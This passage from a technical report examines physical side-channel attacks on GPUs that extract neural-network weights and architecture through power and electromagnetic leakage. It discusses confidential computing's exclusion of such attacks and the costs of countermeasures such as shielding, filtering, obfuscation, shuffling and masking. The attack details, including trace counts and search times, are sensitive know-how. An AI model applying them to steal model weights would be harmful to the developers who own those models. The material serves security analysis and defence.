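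### Whether the exclusion is reasonable

Vendors have good arguments for excluding these attacks from confidential computing's threat model. Data centers restrict entry and vet their technicians, so a stranger would have trouble getting a probe near a GPU. Extracting the weights from an H200 would probably require working around its cooler and recording for months. No chip designer can guard against every possible measurement, and if the exclusion is clear, customers at least know which attacks they are not protected from.

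The experiments so far also provide little evidence about GPUs that support confidential computing. *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* used Jetson boards and an RTX 4090. NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms, so none of these targets could have run in confidential mode. Flashbots, which operates the cryptocurrency service BuilderNet, made a similar argument after interposer attacks on CPU enclaves. It said that the attacks already fitted its threat model and that the researchers' laboratory setup did not represent its production system.

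Building security helps against outsiders and against a lone employee, who would struggle to hide recording equipment for weeks. It doesn't help if the hosting operator is the attacker, or if a government orders the operator to cooperate. The operator employs the guards and technicians, decides who enters the building, and can keep a server on a bench for as long as the recordings take. NVIDIA describes theft by the infrastructure owner as the biggest risk for companies that provide models.

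In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers at outside cloud providers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer manages the software, and NVIDIA places the infrastructure owner outside the "runtime trust boundary," but the owner still has physical access to the servers.

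NVIDIA's technical documentation promises to isolate confidential virtual machines from privileged host software, which leaves room for attacks that don't use software. The company's promotional claims are broader. When NVIDIA announced that its GPUs will help run Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles AI requests from Apple devices, on Google Cloud, it wrote that no one, "not even the system's builders," can look at users' data. A physical attack called TEE.fail has already undermined promises of this kind. It is a three-minute interposer attack on the CPU's memory that also requires control of the operating system, and Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that customers can no longer trust NVIDIA's confidential computing once someone has carried it out. Without taking any measurements of the GPU, the attacker steals the CPU's attestation keys and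 can then run GPU work outside the protected environment while still passing attestation.

How much the exclusion matters also depends on what the attacker wants to learn. A network's weights are much safer for now than its architecture, which is the most exposed because an operator could try to infer it from the current in a GPU's power cable without touching the cooler.

The lack of a demonstrated side-channel attack on a data-center GPU in confidential mode is only moderately reassuring, because researchers tend to start with hardware that is cheap and easy to open, and methods improve. Physical attacks can also become cheap suddenly, as interposer attacks did.

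The exclusion of power and electromagnetic attacks probably matters little to a customer who trusts the hosting company but worries about hackers or a curious administrator. If the customer distrusts the company itself, confidential computing still protects against the company's software, but attestation cannot show that nobody is measuring the GPU, so the customer needs another reason to believe that.

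### Models on a customer's own premises

Some organizations cannot send their data to a cloud, so the model has to run on their premises. Google offers its Gemini models this way, using Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, IT-Online reported. Dell and SpaceXAI use the same technology to protect model weights on Dell's systems, according to NVIDIA.

In these arrangements the developer wants to hide the weights from the customer, who owns the building and often the server. The customer can also run any prompt thousands of times, with nobody else's requests in the batch, while a technician takes measurements. Contracts may forbid this, but the developer would have trouble detecting it.

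The threat therefore resembles the one in *BarraCUDA*, where the attacker owns the device, though the GPU here is much larger and harder to probe.

NVIDIA also supports confidential computing on the RTX PRO 6000, a professional Blackwell card that is smaller than an H200 server. Its memory chips are separate from the processor, as on the consumer cards in the radio experiments. This may make it easier to attack than a GPU with on-package memory, but nobody seems to have published a test.

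The exclusion is much easier to accept when an organization runs its own model on its own servers, because the people who control the room are also the ones an attack would harm. Ordinary locks and staff checks protect their interests.

### Edge devices and NVIDIA's answer to BarraCUDA

Most edge devices don't have the option of confidential computing. NVIDIA does not list its Jetson boards among the platforms that support it. Having a recent GPU does not guarantee support either. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer asked about the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a Blackwell GPU, and was told that it does not support the feature, although larger Blackwell systems do.

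Adding confidential computing would probably not have stopped *BarraCUDA*. Under its threat model, the device's software is already secure and the attacker cannot read the weights through it. The probe picks up changes in running totals, which the GPU has to compute from decrypted weights.

Horvath and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, which acknowledged them. NVIDIA recommends that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage.

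Restricting physical access is workable advice for a company that keeps its devices in a locked cabinet or a guarded factory. A company that sells cameras or drones cannot follow it because the buyer takes the device home, though the company can make the case harder to open.

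## Countermeasures and what they cost

The owner of a network can keep an attacker's sensor away from the GPU, weaken the signal, hide it in other activity, or change the computation so that the signal no longer depends on the secret. The table lists the main defenses in that order, leaving out link and memory encryption because they do not stop these signals.

| Defense | What it could protect | Works if the attacker holds the device? | Evidence on GPUs | Main cost |
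|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and locks | Everything | No | Range of each attack | Space and guards |
| Metal shield | Everything, against radio attacks | No | Proposed | Size and expense |
| Supply filter | Fast signals at the power cable | No | Proposed | Size and expense |
| Small batches | Architecture | Partly | Proposed | Idle cores |
| Background load | Architecture | Partly | Tested with a magnetic sensor | Power and time |
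| Discarded extra steps | Architecture | Yes | Tested with a magnetic sensor | Time |
| Disguised layers | Architecture | Yes, unless the attacker can reverse them | Tested with profiling software | Time |
| Shuffling | Weights | Yes | Proposed | Random numbers and time |
| Masking | Weights and inputs | Yes | Proposed | At least twice the multiplications |
| Starting sums from the bias | Weights | Yes | Proposed | Very little |

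### Distance and locks

A locked case stops the cheap magnetic sensor, which must be within millimeters of the power cable. Defending against radio attacks requires securing a much larger area. ModelSpy, the attack in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, worked from up to 6 meters away, so moving the computers to the middle of a building would put them out of range of the equipment used in that test. A concrete wall would not stop the attack, and a larger antenna extends its range.

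Maia and colleagues point out that the owner cannot expect to detect their sensor, because it does not change any code or hardware. Near-field attacks on weights are easier to notice, since the attacker has to remove the heat sink. A switch in the case could detect this and make the device erase its model, but an attacker who buys several copies of the product can practice bypassing the switch.

### Shields and filters

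A changing magnetic field drives currents in a sheet of metal, and these currents produce a field that opposes the original one. Faster changes drive stronger currents. Inside the metal, the field falls to about 37% of its strength over a distance called the skin depth:

δ = √(ρ / πfμ)

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is the metal's magnetic permeability. For copper, this gives:

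| Signal | Frequency | Skin depth |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signal used by ModelSpy | 5 GHz | 0.0009 mm |
| Core clock of the RTX 4090 | 2,565 MHz | 0.0013 mm |
| Fast changes in the supply current | 10 kHz | 0.65 mm |
| Slow changes in the supply current | 100 Hz | 6.5 mm |

At 5 GHz, a layer of copper 0.01 mm thick is 11 skin depths deep and lets through about one part in 50,000 of the field. At 100 Hz, a sheet 1 mm thick removes only about 14%. A closed box does better because currents can flow all the way around it, but that advantage also shrinks as the frequency falls, and copper does not block a steady magnetic field at all.

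In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would solve the far-field problem without changing the computation, but they did not measure this. An ordinary computer case is not a good shield because it needs openings for air and cables. At 5 GHz, a slot about 3 cm long lets radio waves through easily, and a cable can carry the signal outside and radiate it. These leaks are probably why Zhan and colleagues could still detect a memory clock from 3 meters away when the computer had an all-metal case. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a proper shield makes the machine larger and more expensive but hardly slows it down, and such measures are common in military and industrial equipment.

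Low-frequency magnetic signals can escape a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) put a computer in such a cage and received its GPU's magnetic signal with a sensor in a nearby drawer. They acknowledge that shielding can block a gigahertz radio version of the same transmission. Software on the computer deliberately produced the magnetic signal to smuggle out data, which makes it easier to receive than an accidental one. The test therefore does not show that an attacker could read a network's layers through a cage.

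Iron and some nickel alloys block slowly changing magnetic fields better than copper because the field tends to stay within the metal instead of escaping. Twisting the power cable's supply and return wires together would be cheaper, and would reduce the field by making the two wires' fields cancel more completely.

An owner can also try to smooth the current itself. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* suggests analog filters, which typically use capacitors to supply short bursts of current. The capacitance required is

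C = IΔt / ΔV

where I is the extra current, Δt is how long it lasts and ΔV is how far the voltage may drop. If a layer draws an extra 10 amperes for a millisecond and the voltage may drop by 0.1 volts, the filter needs 0.1 farads, or a hundred capacitors of 1,000 microfarads each. To cover a burst of one nanosecond, it needs only a tenth of a microfarad. A filter of reasonable size can therefore hide what happens within a clock cycle, but not where one layer ends and the next begins.

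An attacker with physical access to the device can unscrew a shield or measure on the GPU's side of a filter. Horvath and colleagues even found that the capacitors on the Jetson boards were a convenient place to put their probe.

### Small batches and unfamiliar software

Small batches weaken the signal at the power cable because the GPU never sustains a high load. Maia and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this defense and expect a better sensor to work with smaller batches. The defense could waste much of a large GPU's capacity, because most of the cores would be idle.

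Small batches do not protect the weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from both Jetson boards with a batch of one. Small batches may put inputs at greater risk, because a user's data no longer mixes with anyone else's.

Maia and colleagues also suggest running the network with unusual software for which the attacker has no training examples. In the closest measurement, ModelSpy's labeling accuracy fell to 66.9% for TensorFlow and 82.8% for PyTorch when the framework was unfamiliar. Custom software might lower accuracy further, but an attacker who gets a copy can train on it.

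### Running other work at the same time

A GPU can run several programs at once, so a second program's signals can mask those of the network. Maia and colleagues ran a GPU stress test in the background while the network processed a large batch, which completely distorted the magnetic signal. The stress test also used more power and might shorten the GPU's life.

In a further test with smaller loads on a GTX 1080, light background use did not affect the attack's accuracy. Accuracy fell noticeably once the extra work took up about 35% of the GPU, when its signal peaks were about as high as the network's. At 45% to 50%, the extra work masked the network's signal and accuracy dropped below 50%. The network itself used between 10% and 45% of the GPU, so the defense can require as much computing power as the work it protects.

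These figures probably overstate the protection, because the classifier had learned only from clean recordings. A real attacker could run the same background program on their own card and train a classifier on the mixed signal. There is some evidence that classifiers cope well with noise. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) cites DeepSniffer, an attack that uses the GPU's memory traffic. Random noise of 5% to 30% of the signal's amplitude raised its error rate only from 0.08 to 0.16.

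*Peering Inside the Black Box* proposes running dummy inferences alongside the real one. It warns that this could slow the real one considerably and cost companies money, but reports no test. On a small GPU, the dummy inferences may also fail to run at the same time as the real one. Horvath and colleagues explain that when one GPU function uses up most of the chip's resources, the next has to wait until it finishes.

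Jamming the GPU's radio signal from outside the computer is another option. A busy Wi-Fi access point 1 meter from the computer lowered ModelSpy's labeling accuracy by about 9 percentage points, but one at 2 meters made almost no difference. The GPU's signal covers a wide band, so an attacker could tune to a quieter frequency. Jamming the whole band from 5 to 6 GHz would disrupt Wi-Fi, and deliberate jamming is illegal in many countries.

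Added noise is a weak defense for weights because the attacker can average over many traces. The number of traces needed grows with the square of the noise. Doubling the noise would raise the average number needed for the INT8 attack on the Orin Nano from 300,000 to 1.2 million, which would still take less than a day to record.

### Adding and disguising layers

Maia and colleagues tried running extra convolutions, normalizations and pooling steps on a copy of the data and discarding the results, because the power-cable signal does not show whether the network uses a step's result. Their classifier still labeled every kind of step correctly, but the extra steps spoiled the reconstructed layout. The delay grows in proportion to the number and size of the extra steps. Software that optimizes networks often deletes steps whose results go unused, so the owner has to prevent it from deleting these.

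Fake computation also has to resemble real computation in the trace. Otherwise an attacker can remove it before analyzing the trace, as *BlackJack* (2023) points out for dummy instructions in encryption software.

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) changes a network's layers without changing its output. The tool can split a convolution into smaller ones and combine the results, insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged, or add the output of a layer whose weights are all zero. It can also stop the software from merging steps. Splitting one convolution in two slows it by 21% to 27%, and adding a pass-through layer slows it by 39% to 89%. A search program therefore changes only some layers, staying within a time limit the user sets.

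Disguising a ResNet-18 slowed it by only 2% on an RTX 3090, and the attacker's reconstruction needed 44 corrections, or 2.44 per real layer. But Li and colleagues measured this with NVIDIA's profiling software and only assumed that the defense would also work against electromagnetic attacks. Their attacker also had not trained on disguised networks.

In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi and colleagues gave the attacker a copy of the open-source obfuscation tool. They used it to disguise 2,000 random networks, then trained a translation model to recover the original sequence of layers from each disguised one. On an RTX 2080 Ti, the model cut the error rate by 52% on average. They proposed choosing the tool's changes at random so that there is no pattern to learn.

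In *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) instead tried to make all the layers look alike. Allowing 20% more running time gave an average of 1.7 errors per layer, and allowing 60% more raised this only to 1.96. The translation attack reduced the average to 0.9, compared with 0.31 for a network disguised with Li and colleagues' tool. These measurements also came from profiling software.

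Hiding a network's architecture does not necessarily protect the network from being fooled. In the *DNN-Alias* experiments, misleading images made with a recovered copy of VGG-11 fooled the original 98% of the time when the architecture was undisguised, but only 0.2% of the time when it was disguised. However, images made with an ordinary ResNet-34 worked 88% of the time, so an attacker could have ignored the side channel and tried a few public networks.

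### Shuffling the multiplications

The defenses for weights mostly come from cryptography. Horvath and colleagues recommend shuffling and masking for GPUs but test neither.

Batina and colleagues proposed shuffling as a countermeasure for microcontrollers. The software randomly reorders the multiplications in a layer each time it runs the network, so a given weight does not appear at a fixed point in the trace. If the GPU can handle the weight at any of p equally likely moments, an attacker who watches one moment sees the weight in only one trace out of p on average. The correlation falls by a factor of p, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of p². *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) gives the same factor and notes that neural networks have many more independent operations to shuffle than ciphers do.

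If the software processed a layer's 32 filters one at a time in random order, an attack that watched a single moment would need 32² = 1,024 times as many traces. An attack that took 300,000 traces would then need about 307 million, which would take more than three months to record at the rate Horvath and colleagues achieved on the Orin Nano. But the attacker could add up the signal from all 32 moments. The sum contains more noise but always includes the weight's signal, so the number of traces rises by a factor of only about 32, to 9.6 million, which would take a little over three days. A GPU also processes many filters at once, which leaves fewer moments to choose from.

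Shuffling the weights within a filter interferes with the attack in another way. The attacker predicts each running total from the one before, and shuffling changes which weights went into that earlier total. Nine weights have 362,880 possible orders. *BlackJack* describes a lower-overhead method that keeps the weights in sequence and randomizes only the starting point. This requires one random number but gives only nine possible orders.

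The shuffling program can itself leak the order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) presents a version that protects against this but takes 2.5 to 3.4 times as long as ordinary shuffling. Because shuffling is a small part of the work, switching from ordinary shuffling to this version adds 4% to the running time of a small two-layer network and an expected 0.49% to 2% for larger ones. The total increase over a network with no shuffling is higher.

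### Masking and starting from the bias

Masking splits a value into random parts, called shares. To multiply an input x by a weight w, the chip picks a random number r and computes

wx = wr + w(x − r)

The attacker knows x but not r, so they cannot predict either product. The table shows two runs with the same weight, 3, and the same input, 5, using 8-bit numbers that wrap around at 256.

| Random share r | Other share, 5 − r | 3 × r | 3 × (5 − r) | Sum |
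|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 61 | 88 | 183 | 15 |
| 77 | 184 | 231 | 40 | 15 |

The first product has three set bits in one run and six in the other, although nothing the attacker knows has changed.

The attacker can still combine the signals from both shares of a masked weight. In a noisy recording, the combined correlation is at best roughly the square of the original. If the unprotected weight has a correlation of 0.01, masking reduces it to about 0.0001 and raises the number of traces needed from 160,000 to 1.6 billion. Masking therefore suits a GPU, where the signal is already weak. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* points out that shuffling the shares makes the combined attack even harder.

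Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications and needs a steady supply of random numbers, which Batina and colleagues describe as very resource-intensive to generate. *MaskedNet* (2019) describes a masked network with single-bit weights, built in dedicated hardware. According to the paper, the overhead should grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, layers and bits.

ReLU is harder to mask than multiplication because it depends on whether the total is positive, which can't be determined from either share alone. The shares in the table add up exactly because they are whole numbers, but many models use floating-point numbers, where adding and subtracting a large random value causes rounding errors. The programmer also has to control which registers the GPU uses, because if one share overwrites the other, the number of flipped bits depends on both and may reveal the secret.

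Chip designers could instead use balanced logic, which switches the same number of bits whatever the data. A balanced circuit that stores 0011 also stores its opposite, 1100, so every 4-bit value is stored with exactly four 1s. Balanced logic needs a larger chip and cannot protect existing GPUs.

Horvath and colleagues propose a much simpler change for convolutions. The software they attacked starts each sum at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it started from the bias, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together. In FP16, that means up to 2³² pairs. If both numbers lie in the usual range of 35,000 candidates, a search at *BarraCUDA*'s rate would take

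35,000 × 6 minutes ≈ 146 days

on one machine. The change should cost almost nothing, because the GPU has to add the bias at some point anyway. But the long search is necessary only once per filter, after which the other weights are as easy to recover as before. With 1,000 machines it would take about three and a half hours.

The method does not work for the INT8 networks in *BarraCUDA* because their biases are floating-point numbers, which cannot be included in an integer sum. It also needs a network with biases. EfficientNet-B0 has none in its convolutional layers, so Horvath and colleagues had to add some for their experiment.

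### Combining defenses

Masking and shuffling leave the architecture largely visible, because the layers still run in the same order and keep roughly the same relative sizes. Disguising the architecture leaves the weights exposed, because the GPU still multiplies real inputs by real weights. The disguise does not change the network's output, so an attacker who recovers the disguised layers and their weights has a working copy. Protecting both the architecture and the weights therefore takes at least two defenses, and their delays add up.

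Someone who controls their own building can avoid most of this overhead with locks and good electromagnetic shielding. A customer who rents a GPU from an operator they distrust doesn't have this option, because the operator can open the rack. The customer can still disguise the model's architecture or run background work, since both need only software.

A company that sells cameras or drones is usually most concerned with protecting its model's weights. Shuffling and masking would require new versions of the GPU functions that do the multiplications. Without the source code of TensorRT's functions, the company would have to write its own versions, which would probably be slower, or persuade NVIDIA to add the protection.
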